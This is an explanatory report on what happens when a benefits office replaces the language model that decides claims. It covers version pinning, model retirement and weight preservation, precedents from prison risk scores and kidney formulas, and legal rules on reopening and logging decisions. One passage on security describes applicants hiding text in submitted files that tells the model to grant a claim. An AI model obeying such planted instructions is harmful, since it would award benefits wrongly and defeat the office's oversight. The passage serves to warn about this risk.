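OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for them. Customers have to ask its sales team, and OpenAI does not publicly commit to a price or a minimum period. The arrangement suits large, steady workloads better than those of a small office, because reserved computers cost money even when there are no claims to decide. An office that depends on this option should reach an agreement with OpenAI before adopting the model, while it can still choose another supplier.

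The most reliable way to keep a version in service is to run a model with openly available weights in-house. The office can then save the weights, serving software and settings together, and no supplier can retire the copy. The office can also control batch sizes, or use software whose output doesn't depend on them, to remove a source of variation that it couldn't remove if it rented the model.

The office then takes over the supplier's work. It needs suitable hardware, staff who can run it, and security updates for the surrounding software. Those updates can affect the calculations. Hardware also wears out, and its replacement may not produce exactly the same results. The office would need to rerun its stored cases after each change, but it could choose when to make each change and keep the old setup until the tests were finished.

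A customer could also seek an escrow clause covering the model's weights. In software escrow, a third party keeps a copy of a program and releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier going out of business. For a model, retirement could be one of those events. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers this in its published retirement terms, and suppliers have strong reason to refuse because the weights are among their most valuable secrets. The customer would also need the serving software and enough computing power to run the model.

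More modest contract terms are more plausible. FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning* advises financial institutions to seek clear version names, detailed release notes, advance notice, and the right to keep using a pinned version for a reasonable period while they prepare to move. It also calls for suppliers to let customers test new versions on their own data. These terms would give the office more time to switch, but not permanent access.

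### Preserved weights and access

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses significantly within the company after the promise was made. Its reasons include future research, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

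A developer can preserve a model without keeping it in service. Storing the weights is cheap, but answering requests takes computers with the weights loaded and engineers to maintain the service. Anthropic says it still retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to the number it offers. It hopes to make past models available again one day but hasn't set a date.

Claude Opus 3 has been retired, but paying users of Anthropic's app can still use it and developers can request access, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose this model partly because users and researchers were fond of its character. It has not promised to do the same for other models, so a benefits office using Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no similar assurance. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi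 praised the commitment but wrote that much work remained to find practical ways of preserving access.

If the model's weights are preserved, the office might be able to rerun an old claim, though it couldn't demand this. To recreate the original conditions, it would also need the old instructions, guidance, past cases and settings. Even then, a claim that the model granted in 55 per cent of runs could be refused when rerun. A record made at the time of the decision is therefore more useful than the possibility of a rerun. FINOS recommends logging which version produced each decision, and the office should store the full input and output with it.

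### The case against keeping a version indefinitely

Pinning a model version for too long preserves known faults. In the invented example of 10,000 claims, the successor corrected 150 errors and introduced 90. If the office received 200 claims a week and kept the old model for another year, it would make about 60 more wrong decisions than if it had switched. Staff could prevent some of them by improving the instructions, for example by telling the old model to check the end of every file for a doctor's letter. New instructions would also change how the office decides cases, and they would not fix every fault.

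Security also gets worse with age. Applicants supply many of the documents the model reads, and an applicant could hide text in a file telling the model to grant the claim. A trick that works on a pinned version may keep working until someone changes the model or its safeguards. Running an open model in-house doesn't remove this risk, because attackers can download the same weights and practise on them.

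FINOS warns that a pinned model can perform worse when the data it receives changes, even though the model stays the same. It therefore recommends monitoring pinned models for declining performance and newly discovered weaknesses, and describes pinning as a way to control upgrades, not to avoid them indefinitely.

An office may still have good reason to skip some releases. Every switch takes staff time and changes the outcome of some close cases, and a small gain in average accuracy may not justify either. The office could set a date for reviewing its pinned version and list events that would prompt an earlier review, such as the discovery of a serious security flaw or a group of claims that the model keeps getting wrong. If it rents the model, it will often have to decide by the supplier's retirement date anyway. An office that runs its own model has no such deadline, so it needs a review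 date more.

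## Records from institutions that replaced a formula or a human decider

Few institutions have used language models long enough to have a record of replacing them. But institutions have replaced human deciders and scoring formulas for decades, and some have published how many people a change affected and how they handled cases already under way.

### How much depends on who decides

People who fear persecution at home can apply for asylum in the United States, where a clerk often assigns the case to an official at random. Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag (2007) found in *Refugee Roulette* that the result depends heavily on which official decides the case. In Miami's immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. The judge's gender and earlier career also made a difference, as did whether the applicant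 had a lawyer.

If those two judges received similar cases, replacing one with the other would change at least 83 decisions in 100 (88 − 5). They were extremes, so most replacements would change fewer. Two judges with equal grant rates could still disagree on individual cases, as two equally accurate models can. Asylum records can't show how often any two judges would disagree, because each judge decided different people's cases.

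In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun, Şirin and Chen used machine learning to predict the outcomes of asylum cases. Using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality, their software was right about 80 per cent of the time on the day a case opened. Some of that accuracy comes from predicting whichever outcome is more common, and nationality partly reflects real differences in the danger applicants face.

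Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* treats such gaps as a familiar problem in US agencies. Nobody has found an easy solution. Schoenholtz and colleagues rejected quotas and recommended better training and more independent appeals. The immigration lawyer Stephen Legomsky, quoted in *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (Washington University in St. Louis), warned against drastic responses and argued that some inconsistency may have to be accepted.

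Using one language model instead of many officers changes when decisions are inconsistent. In an office with 50 claims officers, Ruiz and Marsh might get different answers in the same week because different officers read their files, but when one officer retires, only about 2 per cent of claims get a new decider. An office with a single model probably treats people more alike between replacements, but replacing the model gives every claim a new decider on the same day.

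### PATTERN, a risk score for federal prisoners

The US First Step Act of 2018 lets many federal prisoners earn time towards early release by taking part in approved programmes. How much they earn depends partly on PATTERN, a tool that predicts the chance of a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years of release. PATTERN adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history and recent misconduct, and places each person in one of four risk categories. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022), people in the minimum and low categories can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes, while those in the medium and high categories earn 10. People in the two higher categories generally can't use their credits to leave early.

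When the government revised PATTERN in January 2020, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2020) announced that it would review existing scores and that some people could move from low to medium risk. Later that year, two outside consultants checked the revised tool, version 1.2, and found errors in the published scoring sheet. For example, the sheet gave women up to 20 points for criminal history on the scale for violent reoffending, when the maximum should have been 10.

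The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) also describes more fundamental errors in the data used to develop the tool. The developers had accidentally counted each day in a prison industry job as a separate completed programme. They had also used people's age at release, although prison staff score people by their age at assessment.

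The consultants recalculated the points with corrected data, which changed 37 of 60 weights. They then scored all 130,669 people in custody on 28 November 2020 under both version 1.2 and a provisional version 1.3. In total, 14,170 people, or 10.8 per cent, changed category. The most important boundary is the one between low and medium, because it affects early release:

| | Minimum or low under 1.3 | Medium or high under 1.3 |
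|---|---|---|
| Minimum or low under 1.2 | 58,549 | 2,585 |
| Medium or high under 1.2 | 2,893 | 66,642 |

The consultants had chosen the new category limits to reproduce the old proportions and reoffending rates as closely as possible. The share of people in the two lower categories rose only from 46.8 to 47.0 per cent, but 5,478 people moved into or out of those categories, which an official looking only at the totals would have missed.

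According to the first edition of the review, published on 20 January 2021, all 14,170 people would be reassessed. A later edition limited this to the 1,745 people whose category changed because of the errors on the scoring sheet. The stated reason was that the Attorney General had not approved version 1.3. The bureau was to finish those reassessments by the end of February. The faulty weights stayed in use for everyone until May 2022.

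Johnson (2022) reported for NPR that about 14,000 people had ended up in the wrong categories. That is roughly how many people the two versions categorized differently, and it equals the number of errors only if the new version categorized them all correctly.

The National Institute of Justice said the bureau would rescore people to make sure that the errors harmed nobody. But rescoring would give some women higher, and therefore worse, scores, because the old sheet gave women too few points on the general scale for recent serious misconduct. The bureau had also used PATTERN as one factor in choosing people for home confinement during the Covid-19 pandemic. The review mentions those choices but includes no plan to re-examine them.

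In May 2022 the government adopted version 1.3 and planned to rescore everyone and recalculate their time credits. The government also raised the upper limit of the low category on the general scale. The U.S. Department of Justice projected that this would increase the share of men in the two lower categories on that scale from 44.0 to 55.2 per cent, and the share of women from 78.3 to 83.2 per cent, so the new limits probably affected more people than the corrected weights did. The Attorney General approved the new limits openly, to let more people earn credits and to reduce racial disparities without endangering the public. But making both changes at once made it harder for prisoners to tell which one had changed their category.

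One known fault remained after the replacement. Version 1.3 overpredicts general reoffending by 2 to 3 per cent for Black men relative to white men, and the consultants found similar differences in the earlier versions. Comparing one version with the next would not have revealed the fault, because both had it.

### The kidney formula

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. A lower estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) means weaker kidneys. In the United States, an adult starts to build up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20 or when dialysis begins. Some formulas raised the result for Black patients, one of them by about 16 per cent. Under that formula, a Black patient whose eGFR would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9, and could not start building up waiting time until their kidneys got worse.

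The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for allocating organs, banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. The ban corrected future assessments but left people already on the list with their existing start dates. In December 2022, OPTN's board considered a proposal to correct those dates, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (2022). OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that, under the resulting policy, Black candidates registered before the ban can receive the waiting time that a race-neutral formula would have given them.

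Every transplant programme had to check its own list. The *Implementation notice* from UNOS, which ran the network, sets out the steps. Staff had to identify the candidates registered as Black or African American, work out whether a race-neutral formula would have qualified them sooner, and send OPTN a request for each candidate who would have qualified sooner. They also had to write twice to all their kidney candidates, whatever their race, and send the first letter before the check. Each programme had to confirm by 3 January 2024 that it had finished, according to OPTN (2024).

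UNOS reports that the median correction was 1.7 years. Good Morning America reported that one patient told TikTok followers the new calculation had moved the start of the wait from April 2019 to 2015. In the first six months, 506 people with corrected dates received a kidney, though some of them would have received one anyway. A study described by the American Kidney Fund found that the policy shortened the recorded waits of more than 21,000 people. It also associated the change with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black patients.

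The correction did not increase the supply of kidneys, so it put some other candidates at a disadvantage. A candidate who had been waiting since 2017, for example, would now have less waiting time than the patient whose date moved to 2015. The correction also came too late for anyone who had died on the list.

Transplant programmes still had to correct waiting times after the 2024 deadline. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, briefed OPTN's board on a proposal to monitor whether they were doing so.

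Programmes could make these corrections because the formula needs only a few inputs, and old blood tests often remain in medical records. If a hospital lacks a result, the patient may be able to supply it.

### Desktop Underwriter and the pending loan

Fannie Mae, a US company that buys home loans from lenders, assesses loan applications with software called Desktop Underwriter. A lender submits an application, receives a recommendation such as "Approve/Eligible", and may resubmit the application if the borrower's details change. Because Fannie Mae may update the software between submissions, the company needs a rule for which version handles the resubmission.

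Fannie Mae processes each loan file in the version of Desktop Underwriter in which the lender created it. According to *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1* (2026), new loans used version 12.1 from the weekend of 21 March 2026, while loans begun in version 12.0 remained in that version. Fannie Mae applied the same rule in 2023, when version 11.1 replaced 11.0.

A loan can stay in its original version only until Fannie Mae retires that version. Fannie Mae retired version 11.1 on the same March weekend. Lenders could still read its old findings, but they had to create a new file to get an updated recommendation. Any loan still in version 11.1 was at least 14 months old by then, so the cut-off probably affected few borrowers. An office that gets 60 days' notice from its supplier could keep the old model only for pending claims that finish within that time.

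A system's standard can change while its version number stays the same. In June 2026 Fannie Mae changed the risk assessment in version 12.1 of Desktop Underwriter and expected a "moderate reduction" in approvals, but gave no figure (*Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1 June Update*, 2026). Fannie Mae added the change to its release notes on 17 June, and it applied only to loans created from 27 June. Two borrowers with identical finances could therefore get different recommendations from version 12.1 if one lender created the loan file on 26 June and the other on 27 June.

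Other parts of the June update did apply to pending loans. For example, the software began using a lender's own interest rate for some adjustable-rate loans if it was higher than the standard one, including when the lender resubmitted an existing file. The November 2025 update also applied to resubmitted loans, except for one change to the minimum credit score, according to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update* (2025). Fannie Mae appears to protect pending loans mainly from changes to its credit standards, and to apply most other changes at the next resubmission.

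### Test equating

Exam boards regularly replace their questions, and the new version may be harder than the old one. To keep scores comparable, they use test equating, which converts scores on one version of a test to the scale of another. One common method includes some of the same questions in both versions.

Suppose an old and a new paper are each marked out of 100 and share 20 questions:

| | Spring candidates, old paper | Autumn candidates, new paper |
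|---|---|---|
| Average on the shared questions | 12 out of 20 | 13 out of 20 |
| Average on the whole paper | 60 | 58 |

The autumn candidates did better on the shared questions by one mark in 20, or 5 per cent, so they would probably have averaged about 65 on the old paper. They averaged 58 on the new one, which makes it about seven points harder, although the raw averages differ by only two points. A score of 70 on the new paper therefore counts as 77 on the old scale.

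The papers may also spread candidates out differently. The board can allow for this with a second adjustment:

old-scale score = m_old + (s_old ÷ s_new) × (new score − m_new)

Here m_new and s_new are the average and standard deviation of the autumn candidates' scores on the new paper, and m_old and s_old are estimates of what these would have been on the old paper. If the standard deviations are equal, a score of 70 becomes 65 + (70 − 58), or 77. If the standard deviation is 12 on the old paper and 10 on the new one, the same score becomes 65 + 1.2 × 12, or 79.4.

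An insurer could convert a new model's risk ratings in the same way. It could have both models rate all the same buildings before retiring the old one, so it wouldn't need to estimate anything from shared questions. If the new model rated buildings eight points higher on average, the insurer could subtract eight from each of its ratings.

Converting scores corrects their general level but not disagreements about individuals. After Zhang and Yang adjusted for GPT-5.5's stricter marking of research proposals, its judgements still differed from GPT-5.4's on 19 per cent of them. The PATTERN consultants matched the new categories to the sizes of the old ones, but more than 14,000 people still changed category. Equating also assumes that both tests measure the same thing. If a new model interprets "good cause" differently, adjusting its scores won't restore the old interpretation.

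### Comparing the remedies

The kidney policy corrected old records, but only where this gave the candidate more waiting time. The table lists these as two separate remedies because an office could choose one without the other.

| Remedy | Example | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version for pending cases | Desktop Underwriter | An old version that still runs | Its errors continue |
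| Protect people who would lose | Kidney corrections that only add time | Old and new results for each person | Others may bear the cost |
| Correct the record back to an earlier date | Kidney waiting times | The original inputs and an agreed correct method | Staff have to check old cases |
| Convert scores to the old scale | Exams, PATTERN categories | Cases or questions common to both versions | Individual results still change |

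The right remedy depends on why the decisions changed. Fannie Mae tightened its standard because of market conditions and loan performance. Those reasons didn't make its earlier recommendations mistakes, so it was reasonable to leave pending loans under the earlier standard. The old kidney formula had delayed people's access to a transplant for a reason that OPTN no longer accepted, so keeping it for everyone already on the list would have prolonged the harm.

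A benefits office would face both situations in the same replacement. If the old model overlooked a doctor's letter, the office has reason to correct that decision, as far as the law allows. If the two models only applied different interpretations of "good cause", the office could use the old interpretation for every claim filed before the switch. If the switch came between Ruiz's and Marsh's filings, that rule would give them different answers. To treat them alike, the office would have to choose one interpretation for both claims.

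Protecting people who would lose out from a change is easiest when the office pays for it. The office could let Ruiz keep the benefit even if it later adopts the stricter reading, and it can calculate how much that would cost. When the number of kidneys or programme places is fixed, protecting some applicants means others go without, so the office should count those others before it decides.

### What carries over to language models

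The prison consultants and the bureau's staff calculated everyone's PATTERN scores separately and confirmed that their results matched before comparing the versions. Two teams using a language model couldn't expect their results to match exactly. In Priest's study of consumer complaints, about 2.5 per cent of decisions changed when the same model read the same text again. At that rate, two teams using the same model to assess 130,669 people would disagree about some 3,300 of them. An office could still estimate how many decisions changed because of a replacement, but its list of the people affected would depend partly on chance.

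Errors are also easier to find and undo in a formula than in a language model. Anyone with the correct scoring sheet could see that PATTERN gave women twice as many points for criminal history as it should have. A language model has no line in its weights for "good cause" that staff could check or correct. A transplant programme can calculate exactly what a race-neutral formula would have given a patient in 2015, but nobody can be as certain how a model without a particular fault would have decided Marsh's claim.

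The administrative parts of these cases transfer more easily. An office can assign claims to versions by filing date, keep the original files, write to everyone who might be affected, and have a named official approve any change in strictness. It can also publish the number of people who moved in each direction, as the prison review did.

An office can correct old decisions without rerunning them exactly if it searches by the reasons recorded for them. Suppose an official rules that employees don't have to ask for another shift before resigning. Staff could search for claims refused because the employee hadn't asked, find Marsh's, and have an official decide those claims again. Because stated reasons can be unreliable, staff should also read a sample of the other refusals in which someone resigned over a change of hours.

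## The legal standing of decisions made by a replaced model

An office can search its records for old decisions that it might want to change, but whether it may change them is a legal question. The answer matters to people the old model favoured as well as to people it refused. Ruiz, for example, still receives benefit under a reading of "good cause" that the new model rejects.

The legal standing of a replaced model's decisions depends largely on why the office replaced it. Often the supplier retires the model on schedule, which is no reason to doubt its decisions. Sometimes the office switches because the successor applies the rules more accurately. That casts some doubt on the old decisions in general, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong. In other cases the office switches because it discovers a defect, for example that the old model never read past page fifty of a file. The office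 then knows what went wrong and roughly who was affected.

Legislators and judges developed the main rules on old decisions for human officials, rating methods and legal doctrines. The rules on reopening, faulty appointments and credit ratings don't mention replaced AI models, so they can be applied to one only by analogy. But the starting point is fairly secure. A judge's judgments stand after the judge retires, and the benefits office, not the model, is answerable for the letter Ruiz received.

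### When a decision becomes final

A decision is final when the time for challenging it has run out and the institution treats the matter as settled. The US Social Security Administration, which pays federal retirement and disability benefits, has detailed rules on finality. A state unemployment office follows its own statute, but the federal rules are a useful example from a very large benefits agency.

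Someone who doesn't ask for a review in time generally loses the right to one, under a regulation that the legal database Casemine reproduces. The agency can still reopen the decision, at the person's request or on its own initiative. The Social Security Administration's *Conditions for reopening* sets the limits, which run from the date of the first decision notice:

| Time since the notice | What allows reopening |
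|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | Any reason |
| Up to four years | Good cause |
| No limit | Listed grounds, such as fraud or a plain error against the claimant |

*Good cause for reopening*, a US regulation published in the government's online eCFR, defines good cause as new and material evidence, a clerical error in calculating benefits, or an error that is clear from the evidence the agency already had. A change of legal interpretation doesn't count if it is the only reason for reopening.

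The Social Security Administration's *Reopening for Good Cause* (2017), part of a manual for the agency's judges, gives examples of clear errors. In one, the official relied on the wrong person's medical report. In another, a claimant sent in a medical report that would have changed the result, but it reached the file only after the decision had become final. The old model made much the same kind of error when it overlooked the doctor's letter. Under an equivalent rule, the benefits office could correct a refusal based on such an error, no matter how old the refusal was.

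Ruiz's file, by contrast, shows no clear error, because the guidance allows either reading. The new model's disagreement doesn't count as new evidence either, because the manual requires evidence that was missing from the original record. The regulation would let the agency reopen the award for any reason within the first 12 months, but under the manual, judges should reopen a case over a changed interpretation only if the result would favour the claimant. Ruiz would therefore keep the benefit. If an official later ruled that employees don't have to ask for another shift, the same rule would help Marsh, but only within those first 12 months.

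The manual also lists sources of a changed interpretation, such as a new regulation, a Supreme Court decision or a formal agency ruling. A shift that appears only in a model's output is none of these, so it is an even weaker reason to reopen old decisions. In one notable exception to the general rule, the agency treats an old decision as containing a clear error if the Supreme Court finds that a law the agency applied was unconstitutional.

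These rules allow the Social Security Administration to reopen a decision but do not require it to. The agency usually does so when the decision meets the conditions and time limits, according to its *Reopening and Revising Determinations and Decisions*.

### Better methods and old results

Courts sometimes change their methods too. Under *Chevron*, a precedent from 1984, US judges had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to work out the meaning themselves. Judges had used the old method for forty years, but the Court said their holdings that particular agency actions were lawful remain precedents "despite our change in interpretive methodology". A ruling's reliance on *Chevron* is at best an argument that it was wrong, and the Court requires more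 than that to overrule it.

By analogy, the arrival of a better model is not by itself a reason to undo the old one's decisions. But the Court was protecting published rulings that agencies and lower courts had relied on for years, while few people besides Ruiz have relied on the decision in Ruiz's case. The analogy is also imperfect because stare decisis keeps a legal rule in force for later cases between other people, whereas finality protects one person's result.

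Other parts of *Loper Bright* give less support to an office that values continuity. The U.S. Supreme Court saw "little value" in a uniform interpretation that is wrong. It also held that an ambiguous statute still has a single best reading, which judges must find. On that view, the letters to Ruiz and Marsh can't both rest on a correct reading of the law, even if experienced officers would accept either. A court hearing Marsh's appeal could choose one reading, and the office would then have to apply it. But some statutes leave the choice to the agency, and judges must respect that. State courts have their own rules on how much weight to give an agency's reading.

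EU law takes a very different approach to credit ratings, which are published opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. Article 8 of the credit rating regulation, available from ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, requires a rating agency to review old ratings when it changes its method. Before making a material change, the agency must publish the proposal and invite comments for a month. After making the change, it must immediately disclose which ratings are likely to be affected and place them under observation. It then has six months to review them and must re-rate any that the change affects.

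An agency that finds an error in its method must immediately notify ESMA and every affected company or government, explain the effect on its ratings, and correct the method. If the error affected any ratings, the agency must also publish it. The regulation imposes more duties for an error than for an improved method, but the same six-month review of the old ratings follows in both cases.

The contrast with Social Security is reasonable because investors continue to rely on a credit rating after it is issued, and agencies have to review every rating at least once a year anyway. Ruiz's award concerns one past resignation. An insurer's risk ratings for buildings are more like credit ratings, so an insurer that replaces its model has good reason to review them by a fixed date, starting with the most doubtful. A disability benefit that runs for years lies in between. The office can use the new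 model to reassess the person's present condition without declaring the original award a mistake.

### Decisions made without proper authority

A decision can also be defective because the model had no legal power to make it. Suppose a court rules that the law required a human officer to decide every unemployment claim. Cancelling all 10,000 of the old model's decisions would take benefits away from thousands of people who were entitled to them.

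US courts have faced a similar problem with officials whose appointments were faulty. Under the de facto officer doctrine, the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office can remain valid even if a flaw in the appointment is discovered later. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ryder v. United States* (1995) traces the doctrine to a fear of the chaos that would follow if people could challenge everything such an official had done. In 1891, for example, the Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge on temporary assignment in Texas who had stayed on after the resident judge died. The defendant had not objected when sentenced.

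Ryder, a member of the US Coast Guard whom a court-martial had convicted of drug offences, objected sooner. He challenged the appointments of two of the three judges on his appeal panel while the case was still before them, because the official who appointed them had no power to do so. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the de facto officer doctrine and gave Ryder a hearing before a properly appointed panel. It saw little risk of disruption, since the faulty appointments affected only seven to ten pending cases.

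In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court found that Congress had unlawfully appointed members of the Federal Election Commission, but it let the commission's past acts stand. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* describes letting past acts stand as one possible outcome, and a new proceeding for the person affected as another.

*Remedying Appointment Clause Violations*, a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, argues that courts should ask whether the fault lay in the office or only in the choice of person to fill it. An 1886 ruling refused to protect people acting in an office that could not lawfully exist.

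A court might make a similar distinction for a model. If the law allowed software to decide claims but the office used an unapproved version, the fault would resemble a defective appointment, and the court would have some reason to leave the old decisions in place. The doctrine would help the office less if the law allowed only people to decide, because no model could have filled the role. A claimant who challenged the model's authority during an appeal would have a stronger case for a new decision than one who complained years later.

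The analogy is loose because a model isn't an officer and has no appointment for a court to examine. The analogy also doesn't apply to a model's routine retirement, since a valid appointment doesn't become invalid when it ends. Where a referee approves each ruling, as in Nevada, the decision is the referee's, though a claimant could argue that the approval had become a formality.

### When an agency changes its position

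Finality protects Ruiz, but Marsh's complaint is that the office changed its position without telling anyone. US federal law has a standard for such changes. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Federal Communications Commission had been more lenient about isolated swear words, then decided that even one could be indecent, and broadcasters challenged the decision. The Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy if it shows that it knows it is doing so and gives good reasons for the new policy.

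The agency doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must give a fuller explanation if the change contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Department of Labor had abandoned its long-standing view that car dealers were exempt from paying overtime to service advisers. The Court found the department's explanation inadequate because dealers had based their pay arrangements on the old view. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court set aside the government's decision to end a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. One reason was that the government had not considered how those people had relied on the programme.

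If a court applied this standard to Marsh's refusal, the office would probably lose. An office can't show that it knew about a change it hadn't noticed. The supplier's retirement of the old version explains why the decision-maker changed, but doesn't justify expecting employees to ask for another shift. Marsh's letter gives a reason for that requirement, but doesn't acknowledge that the office used to decide otherwise. The office's lawyers couldn't add that acknowledgment later, because US courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time.

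Marsh would have more trouble showing that the office had a position to change. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of e-cigarette liquids argued that the Food and Drug Administration had changed its requirements after they applied for approval. The Supreme Court rejected most of this argument because it found the agency's decisions consistent enough with its earlier guidance. The benefits office's guidance never covered whether an employee has to ask first, and one grant that no official reviewed is weak evidence of a policy. Much better evidence would be a hundred grants on the same ground, or the office's test results if they showed that 22 of 25 reversals in close cases went from grant to refusal.

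Marsh might win and still receive no money, because a court normally sends such a case back to the agency, and the office could then openly adopt the stricter reading and refuse the claim again. State law sets the standard for a state office, so the federal cases don't bind it directly.

An office that tests the successor first can meet the standard fairly easily. An official has to choose the reading, acknowledge that it departs from earlier decisions, and explain why. The official should also consider people who may have resigned because they knew what Ruiz got, and perhaps let them claim under the old reading.

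### Legitimate expectation in English law

Under the English doctrine of legitimate expectation, a public body's clear promise or settled practice can oblige it to consult people before departing from it, and sometimes to do what it promised. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a small group of severely disabled patients that they could live at Mardon House for as long as they chose, but later decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be an abuse of power because no public interest was strong enough to justify it.

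Marsh would struggle here too, because the office had made no promise about resignations. If its website had told employees that they didn't need to ask for another shift, Marsh would have a real case, and replacing the model would not be a good reason to break the promise.

Marsh also could not demand the same outcome just because Ruiz got it. In *R (Gallaher Group) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), the competition authority had mistakenly assured one company that it would benefit if other companies appealed successfully against their fines. Some did, and the authority repaid the company. Two others that had settled without such an assurance asked for the same treatment. The UK Supreme Court ruled against them because English administrative law has no separate principle of equal treatment and the authority did not have to repeat its mistake. The ruling is close to Peters's argument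 that wrongly paying one person is a poor reason to pay another.

The two systems therefore give an office different incentives. In the US, an agency can usually go ahead with a change once it has explained it properly. In England, people who can point to a clear promise may get what was promised, but others will find it harder to object to the change. An English office should be careful about what it publishes on how its model decides, since the next model may decide differently.

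### What the office has to record

Lawyers and officials can apply these rules only if they can find out how the old model reached its decision. tianpan.co's *Reproducing an AI Decision Eighteen Months Later*, a post on a software practitioner's blog, describes how quickly this becomes impossible. By the time a customer disputes a loan refusal, the supplier has withdrawn the model, staff have edited the instructions nine times, and the search system has a new index. The office needs to save the following when it decides each claim:

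| Record | What it lets a reviewer check later |
|---|---|
| Exact version and settings | Which model decided, if the office used an alias or switched that week |
| Instructions | Whether the office told the model to expect a request for another shift |
| The applicant's file as the model received it | Whether the doctor's letter ever reached the model |
| Guidance and past cases that the search returned | Whether the model saw Ruiz's case before it decided Marsh's |
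| Full output and reasons | What the model decided, and on what ground |
| The official's name and any edits | Whether a person changed or merely signed the draft |

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) will require high-risk systems, such as a benefits office's, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system works. The Act lists minimum contents only for logs from remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in public places. A benefits office therefore has no explicit duty to log the model's version or its instructions, although a log without the version would be little help in spotting a substantial modification.

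Under *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An office that can reopen decisions after four years would need to keep them far longer than that minimum.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, enacted the Commission's proposed postponement, with a start date of 2 December 2027 for benefits systems. A system already in use by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The recitals of the original Act equate a significant design change with a substantial modification. Replacing the model in 2028 could therefore bring an older system under the Act two years before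 the 2030 deadline.

The Australian Government's *Statement 7* sets a more specific standard. Agencies must capture the information an AI system used to generate a decision, and should be able to show which version of each component was in use at the time, for purposes including appeals and court cases. The statement also recommends storing enough to return to an earlier state of the system, but an agency that rents its model can't do this after the model is retired. The mandatory criterion on version management exempts third-party software products, so it may not apply to a rented model.

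Complete records contain a lot of personal data, and EU data protection law limits how long an office may keep it. tianpan.co suggests putting personal data in a store with deletion dates and keeping a separate long-term audit trail that identifies nobody. An auditor could then see which version was running in March, but an official who reopens Ruiz's claim needs Ruiz's file. It seems better to keep the whole record for as long as someone can reopen the decision, though a deletion date is hard to set where decisions can be reopened for plain errors at any time.

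### Explaining a decision without repeating it

A good record lets the office explain a decision even after it can no longer reproduce it, which would require giving the same model the same input and getting the same answer. To explain the decision, the office has to state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and the part the model played.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of most types of high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

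This right to an explanation formally took effect on 2 August 2026, because Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list its chapter among those with a later date. But the rules that classify benefits systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027, and it is doubtful that anyone can rely on the right before then. The right also applies only where no other EU law already grants it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the General Data Protection Regulation takes priority here. That regulation covers decisions made solely by automated means, so an EU office whose model decided alone would probably owe people an explanation already.

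A rerun of a close claim could go either way, and neither result would show whether the claimant was entitled to benefit. According to tianpan.co, exact repetition reduces the system's processing speed by roughly 60 per cent, even on the office's own computers. A reviewer checks whether a human officer's decision was sound by reading the file and the reasons, not by asking the officer to decide the claim again.

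Access to the model does matter if Marsh suspects that a surname affected the result, because the surname probably wouldn't appear in the model's stated reasons even if it had influenced the decision. The office should test the old model with changed surnames before retiring it, and keep the results with the other records.

In ordinary cases, if an official checks the model's reasons and adopts them, they become the office's own, and a court can then judge whether they justify the decision. If no official does this, the office can report what the model wrote but can't be sure that those reasons are why Marsh was refused.

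### What to do with the 10,000 decisions

When the office reran its 10,000 old claims, the successor decided 400 differently. Suppose staff sort them by direction as well as by cause:

| | Grant becomes refusal | Refusal becomes grant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor corrects an error | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Successor makes a new error | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Close case | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| Total | 220 | 180 | 400 |

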